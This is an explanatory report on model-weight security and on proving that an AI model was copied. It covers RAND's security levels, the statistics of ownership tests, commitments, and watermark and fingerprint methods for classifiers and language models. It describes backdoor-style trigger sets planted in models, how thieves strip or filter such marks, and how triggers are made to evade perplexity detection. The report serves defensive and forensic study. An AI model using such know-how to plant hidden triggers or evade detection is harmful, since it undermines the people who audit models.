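None of these defences stops a thief who can take the model's files. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that getting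 there would take years and require help from national security agencies. Its more immediate advice included keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

Laboratories publish only outlines of their security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It intended them to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states. Google DeepMind's safety framework has referred to RAND's security levels since early 2025.

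Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. At 10 megabits per second, copying it out would take more than 18 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need less than five days. Such limits protect only the developer's own computers, so they would not have prevented the Mistral leak, in which the files came from a customer.

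## What would count as proof that a model was copied?

An owner who finds a suspicious model has to convince others that it is a copy. The accused developer can answer that models trained for the same task often behave alike. An ownership test therefore measures something that a copy would share with the owner's model but an independent model would share only by chance.

### The accuser, the accused and the judge

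The test has three parties. The accuser owns the victim model and holds secret evidence, the accused controls the suspect model, and the judge, who may be a court or an expert both sides trust, runs the test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that 16 published methods follow essentially the same procedure. The evidence is usually a trigger set, a list of secret inputs with unusual target outputs, and the judge makes four checks:

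1. The accuser's own model gives enough of the target outputs.
2. The suspect model does too.
3. The evidence is identical to what the accuser sealed at an earlier date.
4. That date is earlier than the date on which the accused registered the suspect model, if the accused registered it at all.

The judge starts from the null hypothesis that the accused trained the suspect model independently. Wrongly rejecting this hypothesis is a false positive, which harms an honest developer, while wrongly keeping it is a false negative, which lets a thief go free. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out that a false positive can lead to a lawsuit or make a company withdraw a sound model and retrain it.

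Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, gave an early formal account of what such a test needs. They wrote it for backdoor watermarks, which an owner inserts by training the model on the trigger set, but most of it applies more widely:

- The model stays as useful as it was without the evidence.
- Independent models pass.
- The test catches derived models, including ones the thief has altered.
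- Nobody can forge the evidence, either by studying what the owner has made public or by preparing a claim in advance against models they have never seen.

A practical test must also use few resources. Fifty queries use very little, but some methods require the judge to train independent models for comparison. Liu and colleagues needed 18 minutes to train each model on small photographs, but training comparison models is infeasible for a large language model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) adds stealth to the requirements, since a thief who recognises the test queries can block them.

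### How many matches are enough?

Suppose the accuser has 50 secret inputs for a classifier with ten classes, and drew a target label for each at random. An independent model has one chance in ten of matching each label, so it should match about five. The probability that it matches 15 or more is

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.00007,$$

or about 7 in 100,000. Statisticians call this a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses the same formula with 2,000 inputs.

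The one-in-ten chance comes from the accuser's random draw, so it holds however the suspect model behaves on the secret inputs. Adi and colleagues checked this with 100 abstract images. Models without the watermark matched 7% of the labels when there were ten classes and 1% when there were a hundred. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to training data. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before releasing it, then rank all billion possible numbers by how well a model predicts them. If the model never saw the article, the real number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000.

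A threshold of 15 matches is strict enough for testing one suspect, but an owner might scan 10,000 models on a public site. On average, 0.74 independent models would reach that threshold, and if their results are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. False alarms matter more when copies are rare. If only one of the 10,000 models is a copy and the test detects it, the scan flags that copy and, on average, 0.74 independent models. The p-value is therefore not the probability that a flagged developer is innocent.

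The owner can raise the threshold, but will then miss more copies. The last column below is for a copy that a thief has altered so that it matches each label with a probability of only 40%.

| Secret inputs | Matches required | False match, one model | Any false match, 10,000 models | Altered copy missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 7 in 100,000 | 52% | 5% |
| 50 | 18 | 8 in 10 million | 0.8% | 24% |
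| 100 | 28 | 3 in 10 million | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Using more inputs reduces both errors, but Adi and colleagues warn that a very large trigger set makes the model less accurate. *LiteGuard* (2026) recommends treating a match in a scan as a reason for further tests. With a second set of 50 fresh inputs, the probability that an independent model would match both times by chance is about 5 in a billion.

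### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the matches are independent of one another. Suppose the 50 inputs are really ten pictures, each in five near-identical versions with the same label. A model that matches one version will probably match all five, so it needs to match only three pictures by chance to reach 15 matches. The probability of that is 7%, almost a thousand times higher than the formula gives.

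In *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, Li and Shen (2025) account for dependence between answers in their error bound. Their test requires 94 matches out of 128 yes-or-no answers. The bound on the probability of a false match is below one in a million if the answers are independent. It rises to about one in 1,100 if their measure of dependence, which runs from 0 to 1, is one half.

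Some methods, such as fingerprinting, involve no random draw. A fingerprint uses behaviour that the victim model already has, and other models may have it too. For one fingerprint that Liu and colleagues tested, independent models matched up to 28% of the target outputs. A model with that match rate would match at least 15 of 50 target outputs about four times in ten.

The judge then has to estimate the rate of chance matches from control models known to be independent. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, did this for a watermark (they call it a fingerprint) in the way a language model phrases its conclusions. They used the controls to estimate that the chance of a false match was at most 2.95% per answer. For 100 answers and a false positive rate of one in a thousand, they set the threshold at 22 matches. They used a more cautious formula than the binomial, which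 would have given a threshold of 10.

The reliability of such estimates depends on the controls. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Nikolić and colleagues compared suspects with control models in a collection of more than 600. They identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 5–10% of their positive results were wrong. A positive result may justify starting an inquiry, but with that error rate it is a poor basis for a verdict.

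The calculation is also invalid if the accuser chose the inputs after seeing the suspect model's answers. An accuser could try 500 inputs with random labels, find about 50 that happen to match, and present only those. The suspect model would then match all 50, even though the two models are unrelated.

### Commitments and timestamps

To rule this out, the accuser seals the evidence in advance with a cryptographic commitment. A simple kind uses a hash, the scrambling function that also appears in proof-of-work puzzles:

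$$c = H(\text{accuser's name},\ \text{model},\ \text{trigger set},\ r)$$

The accuser publishes $c$ and keeps the contents and $r$ secret. The random string $r$ stops anyone from checking a guess at the contents against $c$, a property called hiding. The commitment is also binding, because nobody can feasibly find different contents that give the same $c$. In a dispute, the accuser gives the contents and $r$ to the judge, who recomputes the hash and compares it with $c$.

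A trusted timestamp shows when the commitment was made. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment on a public board that records the time, such as a blockchain. If the date is earlier than the accuser's first access to the suspect model, the accuser cannot have chosen the inputs based on that model's answers.

A timestamp does not prove that the accuser trained the model. A thief can timestamp a stolen model, and if the real owner never did, the thief has the only dated claim. This is a practical concern because in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp. A timestamp also does not prove that the accuser drew the labels at random, or rule out a trigger set that a dishonest accuser built to match any model trained for the same task.

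An accuser could also seal 10,000 different trigger sets and later open only the one that matches. The odds of a false match are the same as when scanning 10,000 models with one set. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) therefore expresses a threshold as the number of random keys a cheat would have to try before one passed. At a false-match rate of one in a thousand, a cheat would need only about a thousand keys.

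Proof of copying is stronger when the accuser has less choice over the test. In *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024), a hash of all the questions together determines which of 256 responses belongs to each question, so changing one question changes the required answers to all of them. In *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a registration authority assigns the secret key and the test texts, and only the judge sends the queries.

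Opening a commitment makes the trigger set unreliable as future evidence, because a thief who learns the set can train the copy to stop responding to it. Adi and colleagues propose embedding several sets and revealing one per dispute. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without disclosing the secret behind it. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, a system that uses such proofs to show that a model contains a watermark.

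### Four different claims

"This model was copied from mine" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

| Claim about the suspect model | Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| It has the same weights | Comparison of parameters | White-box |
| Someone fine-tuned it from these weights | Related parameters, or inherited behaviour | White-box, or black-box with less certainty |
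| Someone trained it on this model's outputs | A watermark that passed into the student, query logs, training records | Black-box, or the records of both companies |
| Someone trained it on the same data | Signs of memorised examples, training records | Black-box, or the accused's records |

An exact copy is easy to recognise by its file hash, but even a small change to the weights changes the hash. To detect fine-tuning, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues test whether two models started from independent random weights (*Independence Tests for Language Models*, 2025). They tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

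They also confirmed that miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral's customer, derives from Meta's Llama 2. The test traced the weights to Meta, but the leaked model was Mistral's. Proving that one model derives from another therefore doesn't show whose model was stolen, or whether the developer had permission.

Black-box tests can sometimes detect fine-tuning as well. Kuditipudi and colleagues rely on the fact that a language model retains the data from the end of its training best. If the owner shuffled the training data, an independent model's predictions can correlate with that order only by chance. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The owner needs the original training order, and the judge needs the suspect model's token probabilities or an estimate of them.

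Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because the student started from its own random weights. A Chinese laboratory accused of distilling Claude could therefore pass their test even if Anthropic's accusation is true.

The fourth claim is that the suspect model learned from the owner's training data, which can be true even if nobody copied the owner's model. For example, two developers may lawfully train on the same public photographs. Liu and colleagues note that dataset inference, a method that looks for signs of such learning, treats an independently trained model as stolen if the data were the same. Zhang and colleagues add that for ordinary data, nobody can work out the false positive rate, because that would require retraining the suspect model without the disputed examples.

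### If the accused refuses inspection

If a model is on public sale, a judge can test it without the accused's cooperation. Liu and colleagues note that a trigger-set test requires only API access and that the accused need not know about it. *Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text from the suspect model, but it also uses the victim model's logits.

However, the accused still controls the service's answers. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the service to recognise or alter the test queries, while Xiong and colleagues assume that a thief may do so. A negative result from a service the accused controls is therefore weak evidence of innocence.

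White-box tests require the weights, which even an honest developer has good reason to withhold. Xiong and colleagues warn that if any accuser could demand them, people could steal models by making false accusations. A neutral expert could compare the two sets of weights and report only the result, but that also requires the accused's consent or a court order.

Zero-knowledge proofs might let an accused developer answer questions about a model without handing it over. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for calculations on the data or the weights without seeing either. The developer has to cooperate, and researchers are still building prototypes of these proofs of training.

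## How can a mark be hidden in a model, and does it survive changes to the weights?

Nothing in an ordinary network shows who trained it, so a thief who has the files can pass the model off as new work. An owner can put a watermark in the model before releasing it. The watermark can be in the weights, where reading it requires white-box access, or in the model's answers to secret inputs, which anyone able to query the model can check.

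The mark then has to survive changes to the model's files. People may fine-tune the model on their own data, quantise it (store each weight in fewer bits), prune it (set the smallest weights to zero) or merge it with other models by averaging the weights. Honest users make these changes too, for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Even if a mark survives them, a thief who deliberately tries to remove it may succeed.

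### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to write a string of bits into an image classifier. The owner picks one layer and averages its weights over the layer's filters, because a thief could reorder the filters without changing the output. This leaves a list of numbers $w_1, w_2, \dots$ The owner also draws a secret table $X$ of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in row $j$, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

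$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a row is (1, 1, −2) and the weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The weighted sum is −0.1, so the bit is 0. An owner who wants a 1 can shift each weight by 0.05, to 0.35, −0.15 and 0.05, which makes the sum 0.1.

Shifting the weights of a finished network damages it. When Uchida and colleagues tried this, getting every bit right raised the classifier's error from 8.0% to 10.6%. Their method instead adds a second term, called a regulariser, to the loss during training:

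$$E = E_0 + \lambda E_R, \qquad E_R = -\sum_j \big[\, b_j \ln y_j + (1-b_j)\ln(1-y_j) \,\big], \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i X_{ji} w_i}}$$

Here $E_0$ is the ordinary loss on the task, $b_j$ is the bit the owner wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much the message counts. $E_R$ is the usual loss for a two-class classifier, except that $X$ stays fixed and training changes the weights. Many settings of the weights do the task about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also encodes the message. With a 256-bit message in 576 averaged weights, the error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, against 8.04% without the message. The message has to be shorter than the list of weights. Embedding 2,048 bits in 1,152 numbers raised the error to 8.9%.

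All 256 bits survived a second round of training on the same images, as well as fine-tuning on a different image collection. Pruning 65% of the layer's weights changed none of the bits, and pruning 80% flipped two. Removing the smallest weights has little effect because they contribute little to the sums. Uchida and colleagues did not test quantisation, arguing that it distorts a network less than pruning does.

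Overwriting does more harm. Anyone who knows the method can use their own table to train a second message into the same layer. In preliminary tests, this flipped 30.9% of the first message's bits in the smallest of three layers and 0.4% in the largest. Even in the smallest layer, 177 of 256 bits stayed correct, which is still good evidence. A table unrelated to the weights gets about half the bits right, and would get 177 right less than once in a billion tries. But the thief can now read a message without errors from the same model, and only a dated commitment to the table shows whose message came first.

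Access is a more serious limit, because the extraction rule needs the suspect's weights and a service returns only answers.

### A secret set of wrong answers

A backdoor watermark avoids this by putting the evidence in the model's behaviour. The owner includes a trigger set in the training data. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images, one of which they labelled "automobile". They added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones, so each trigger image appeared about ten times in every pass through CIFAR-10.

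Nothing about the abstract image suggests a car, so the network has to memorise the label. It can do this because it has many more parameters than the task needs. ResNet-18, the network in these tests, has about 11 million parameters, and a hundred exceptions take up very little of that capacity. The marked network gave the secret label for all 100 abstract images and classified 93.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 93.4% for an unmarked one. On ImageNet, the marked network scored 66.5% and the unmarked one 66.6%.

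The judge first has to confirm that the secret labels are wrong, since any good classifier would give the correct ones. The judge can then send the trigger images to a suspect service as ordinary queries.

Adi and colleagues allowed the thief as much data and as many training passes as the owner had used. If the owner had included the trigger set from the beginning of training, the mark survived even when the thief replaced the last layer with random numbers and retrained the whole network. A mark added to a finished model was weaker, and on CIFAR-100 the same retraining removed much of it. This difference helps the owner when a thief tries to overwrite the mark, because the thief can only add a trigger set to a finished model. In the tests, the thief's mark faded with further fine-tuning while the owner's remained.

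The mark is less secure when the thief retrains the model for a new task. Adi and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, and it still gave 24% of the secret labels, far above chance with a thousand classes. But to measure this they had to restore the original output layer, because the new task had different labels, and a judge with only black-box access can't do that.

### Secret prompts for language models

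A language model can answer with any text, so its owner can mark it by making it answer a secret prompt with a secret reply. These pairs are watermarks because the owner inserts them, though researchers usually call them fingerprints.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes ten such pairs, tested in 11 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The reply was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. Inserting the pairs required at most 60 training examples and took less than a minute for a 13-billion-parameter model.

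In most of the models, the simplest black-box version lost more than half of its replies when users fine-tuned the model. Putting the jumble inside a dialogue and training the model to produce only the reply, not the jumble, helped. With both changes, all the replies survived in 11 of 12 tests, and 75% survived in the other. A white-box version kept every reply in every test. It changes only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and adds a small component that the owner keeps secret. The owner needs the suspect model's embeddings to check for the mark.

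These marks can reduce a model's performance on other tasks. When Xiong and colleagues tested the method on four models, scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell by 4 to 15 points. Using the same reply for every secret prompt also weakens the evidence. In one fine-tuned model, 36% of inputs that only resembled the secret prompts also produced that reply. Ten matches may therefore reflect a single learned pattern, and shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

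Chain & Hash, the method in *Hey, That's My Model!*, avoids the shared reply by using a hash to assign replies to questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put its capacity at up to 100 question-and-reply pairs. They also tested a kind of pair that Chain & Hash can use, a sensible English question with an unrelated reply, and the model deteriorated significantly beyond 256 pairs.

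### Thousands of pairs

An owner may need far more than 100 pairs, because those revealed in one dispute can't be reused in another. An owner who gives a model to several customers, as Mistral did before the miqu leak, may also want different pairs in each copy to identify which customer's copy leaked.

Nasery and colleagues traced the damage to the replies. An unrelated reply to an ordinary question is very unlikely, so training has to change the model a lot to produce it. They chose replies that are plausible but uncommon. Their method ranks the possible next tokens, skips the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. If the prompt asks for a fruit to bake in a pie, and "apple", "cherry" and "peach" cover the first 80%, the secret reply might be "plum".

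They also used two safeguards during training: pulling the weights back towards the original after every step, and mixing in ordinary text. With these, Llama-3.1-8B took 24,576 pairs without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Tests with 1,024 pairs show what each part contributed:

| Replies | Safeguards | Benchmark score | Pairs left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
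| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The safeguards protect the model but weaken the mark. Adding more pairs also makes each one less likely to survive fine-tuning, though the total number that survive still grows. Of 8,192 pairs, about 5,000 (just over 60%) survived fine-tuning.

Plausible replies are weaker evidence, because an independent model might also output "plum". Each reply is chosen at random from three tokens, so the probability of a chance match is at most one in three. At that rate, an independent model could match 8 of 10 pairs about 0.3% of the time, which is too often for a serious accusation. The probability of matching 77 of 100 by chance is below one in a quadrillion. A test with natural prompts and plausible replies therefore needs many queries, which the large supply of pairs makes possible.

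Customers could also pool their copies and refuse any prompt on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues counter this by putting each pair in the copies of a random subset of customers, so that the colluders' copies all share some pairs. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, about 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify at least one colluder almost every time.

### A secret kept outside the model

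*iSeal*, the system in which a registration authority assigns the secret key, uses that key to generate pairs instead of relying on a fixed list. The key determines the weights of a small encoder, which turns a passage of text into a coded input. The owner trains the model to recover the passage from the coded input. One key can therefore generate as many test inputs as the judge needs, and there are $2^{128}$ possible keys.

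The judge scores how similar the output is to the passage, so a few changed words don't make the test fail. The output also carries an error-correcting code, extra symbols that let the judge reconstruct damaged ones. Inputs made with a wrong key never worked in Xiong and colleagues' tests, even when the key was almost right.

The mark passed every test after fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions and after quantisation to 8 bits. Xiong and colleagues call the loss of performance minimal. That is fair for three of the four models in their main comparison, whose SuperGLUE scores fell by one to three points, but the fourth, Mistral-7B, dropped from 64% to 55%. The coded inputs are also not natural language, so a thief could block them by rejecting anything that doesn't read like a real question.

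### Rare triggers and natural ones

A standard way to spot such inputs is to measure their perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average perplexity of 1,302 for jumbled triggers like those in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, compared with 89 for ordinary instructions. A filter could therefore block the jumbled triggers with little effect on ordinary users.

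Natural-language triggers are harder to filter, with an average perplexity of 153, but ordinary users may set them off by accident. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which such triggers misfired about 60% of the time when they appeared at the end of another sentence. A misfire may confuse the user and expose the secret, though replies like "plum" do less harm because they make sense anyway.

Fine-tuning is also more likely to overwrite natural triggers, because the training text contains the same words. Cui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on English instructions pushed about 340 times as strongly on the embeddings of tokens in English triggers as on those in jumbled triggers. Jumbled triggers therefore survive fine-tuning better, but they are also easier to filter.

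Their own triggers, published in July 2026, are a compromise. They take a sentence in one of 12 languages that are less prominent in training data than English and Chinese, such as Bengali, Polish or Vietnamese, then replace some of its nouns with words from another such language and borrow some of that language's grammar. Fine-tuning in English affected these tokens about 24 times less than it affected English triggers. The difference might be smaller if a thief fine-tuned the model in one of the trigger languages, such as Bengali.

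There are 132 pairs, 11 for each language. Cui and colleagues insert them by calculating a change $\Delta$ to a few weight matrices. If $W$ is such a matrix, $k_0$ is the internal vector for a piece of ordinary English or Chinese text, $k_1$ is the vector for the trigger and $v_1$ is the result that leads to the secret reply, they want

$$(W+\Delta)k_0 = Wk_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (W+\Delta)k_1 \approx v_1$$

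The first condition preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text, and the second plants the reply. A further step weakens the parts of $\Delta$ that have little to do with the trigger's language. After this step, the first condition generally holds only approximately, but the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 72.5% to 72.3%.

The triggers had an average perplexity of 96, close to that of ordinary instructions. Software that identifies languages was better at catching them, flagging 37% as mixed or unexpected. Placing each trigger inside a longer question, mostly in one language, cut the share flagged to 4%, compared with 3% for genuine questions. None of the pairs misfired in tests with these longer questions.

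The table gives the percentage of secret replies that each model still produced after one kind of change:

| Model | No change | Fine-tuning, general | Fine-tuning, maths | 8-bit | 4-bit | 30% pruned | 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 68.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 91.6 | 87.7 | 60.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 93.3 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 81.5 | 69.8 | 52.4 | 9.2 |

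The fine-tuning here was mild, a single pass over 6,000 examples. *Instructional Fingerprinting* used three passes over 15,000 to 73,000 examples, so its higher survival rates were measured under a harder test.

Quantisation did little damage to the largest model's mark, but pruning 40% of the weights removed most of the secret replies from all three models. Even so, 17% of 132 pairs is about 22 matching replies, which could be convincing if unmarked models almost never give them.

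Merging is the ordinary change whose effect on marks is least settled. Averaging a marked model with unmarked ones dilutes the mark, and researchers have proposed this as a way to remove it. Nasery and colleagues offer countermeasures, but Cui and colleagues still list merging and heavy pruning as open problems.

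## Can a mark pass from a model's answers into a copy trained on them?

A thief who copies a model by training a new network on its answers gets none of the owner's weights, so a message hidden in those weights is lost. A trigger set is usually lost too, because the thief doesn't know the secret inputs and never sends them to the owner's model, so the new network isn't trained on the odd answers that go with them.

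Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show this with a tiny network. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and it should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner adds a secret exception, so that the network also answers "yes" whenever $x_2$ is −1. It computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2+2) + 1$$

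and answers "yes" unless $z$ is negative. For ordinary inputs, $z$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, as the task requires. If $x_2$ is −1, $z$ equals $x_1$, which is never negative. A thief who queries only ordinary inputs gets a copy that computes about $0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2 - 1$ for them, which is almost right. But if $x_2$ is −1, the copy's $z$ is at most −0.04, so it answers "no" and the exception is gone.

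The same happened with a real digit classifier. The marked model gave the secret label for nearly all the trigger images, while a copy trained on its answers to ordinary digits did so for only 0.3% of them, after subtracting chance matches. A mark can reach such a copy only if it changes the model's answers to ordinary queries.

### Wrong answers chosen by a secret key

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, have the service answer a few ordinary queries wrongly. If a customer trains a student on the answers, the wrongly answered inputs become its trigger set. For each input $x$, the service computes a hash from $x$ and a secret key $K$, and reads the first 128 bits as a number. It gives a wrong answer if

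$$H(K, x)_{\text{first 128 bits}} < r \times 2^{128}$$

where $r$ is the share of queries it wants to mark. The remaining bits determine how it shuffles the class probabilities to produce the wrong answer. The same input always gets the same answer, so repeating a query from another account reveals nothing.

Different customers send different inputs, so each ends up with a different trigger set, and a match can also show whose queries trained the copy. The set grows with the number of queries. If $r$ is 0.5%, a thief who sends 2,000 queries receives about ten wrong answers, and one who sends 10,000 receives about 50.

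*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reproduces DAWN's results against an extraction attack by Juuti and colleagues. A copied traffic-sign classifier gave 98% of the secret wrong answers, and its accuracy was 61% with or without DAWN. A copied digit classifier gave all of the secret wrong answers, but they also lowered its accuracy from 95% to 79%.

A thief can try to stop the copy from memorising the wrong answers. Szyller and colleagues tried networks too small to memorise them, but those networks could not do the task either. Training methods that discourage memorisation weakened some marks but made the copies' accuracy unstable. Because any change to a picture changes its hash, a thief could also send slightly altered versions of a picture and discard the picture if the answers differ. DAWN can counter this by hashing a coarse internal description of the picture,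 though the experiments that trained copies hashed the picture itself.

The main drawback is that honest customers get wrong answers too. Measured accuracy fell by at most 0.5%, which may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but is hardly acceptable for reading medical scans.

### Tying the mark to the task

Jia and colleagues change how the model learns its trigger set, rather than altering the service's answers. Suppose the owner adds a small square to pictures of the digit 1 and trains the model to label them 9. A network tends to recognise the square with neurons that it hardly uses for ordinary digits, so ordinary queries reveal little about those neurons. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the marked 1s and genuine 9s in similar ways, so that a copy that learns to recognise 9s also learns part of the mark.

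To measure how well the two groups mix inside the network, they use the soft nearest neighbour loss:

$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the network's internal representation of picture $i$, $y_i$ is its group (marked or genuine), and $T$ controls how quickly the influence of distant pictures fades. Take a marked picture with one marked neighbour at a squared distance of 1 and one genuine neighbour at a squared distance of 4. With $T = 1$, the fraction is 0.95 and the picture contributes 0.05 to the sum. If the genuine neighbour moves in to a squared distance of 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.69. A high value therefore means that the groups overlap, and training rewards this by subtracting the SNNL of each layer $l$ from the ordinary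 loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \kappa\sum_l \text{SNNL}_l$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between the mark and the task. In the tests, the thief had the victim's training images and labeled them with the victim model. The last two columns give the percentage of trigger images that the copy gave the secret label, minus chance matches.

| Task | Victim's accuracy, ordinary mark | Victim's accuracy, entangled mark | Ordinary mark in copy | Entangled mark in copy |
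|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken commands | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Marking lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and the mark was hard to remove from the copy. On two of the tasks, pruning neurons until fewer than 20% of the secret labels remained lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

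The mark is much less dependable on the harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, even the owner's model gave the secret label for only 26% of the trigger images, and the results for copies varied so much between runs that some copies probably carried almost no mark. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. That level of confidence is too low for a serious accusation. The calculation also treats the matches as independent, even though all the trigger images share one square and one label.

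### A preference for certain words

A language model can carry a mark in its choice of words. In a widely used method known as KGW, the service uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before choosing each token. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. If $\delta$ is 3, this multiplies a green token's odds against the red ones by about 20. A reader sees ordinary text, but someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens:

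$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)N}}$$

$G$ is the number of green tokens among $N$, and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. If $\gamma$ is a quarter, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 green ones. Finding 80 gives a $z$ of 4.9, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 texts.

Developers devised such marks to identify machine-written text, but Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the marks also leave a trace in models trained on that text. The student learns that certain tokens often follow certain others, so it slightly favours green tokens in contexts that were common in its training data, even though it doesn't learn the secret rule.

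### Testing the student

The null hypothesis is that the student never trained on marked text. The key determines the lists at random, so under this hypothesis each token the student generates has a probability $\gamma$ of being green, regardless of which tokens it tends to generate. If the tokens are independent, the p-value comes from the same binomial formula as for a trigger set, with $N$ tokens in place of the secret inputs and $\gamma$ as the chance of a match.

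The trace is weak, so the test needs many tokens. Suppose the student picks green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%. With 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 2.3 and $p$ is about 0.01. With 225,000 tokens, $z$ is about 11 and $p$ is below $10^{-27}$.

With so many tokens, repetition can make the p-value unreliable. A student may keep using one phrase that happens to be green, so the test scores each combination of context and token only once to avoid counting the same coincidence many times. It also skips contexts that already appear in the prompt, because a student can copy marked words from there. Without this second rule, the text-only test gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a student that had never trained on marked text. With the rule, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

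Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model (the student) on 100,000 instructions and answers from a Llama 2 chat model, about 14 million tokens. They varied the share of this data that carried a mark. If the owner could see the student's token probabilities, the test scored the student's next-token predictions on marked text. Otherwise, it scored the student's own answers to 10,000 queries, about 1.5 million tokens.

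| Does the owner know which answers the thief used? | Access to the student | Marked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Token probabilities | 1% | below $10^{-30}$ |
| Yes | Text only | 1% | below $10^{-10}$ |
| No | Token probabilities | 5% | below $10^{-5}$ |
| No | Token probabilities | 10% | below $10^{-10}$ |
| No | Text only | 10% | below $10^{-5}$ |

In this experiment, 5% was 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. Sander and colleagues warn that the necessary share depends on the watermark and how the student is trained. For example, training only a small add-on instead of all the student's weights raised the p-value from about $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-11}$.

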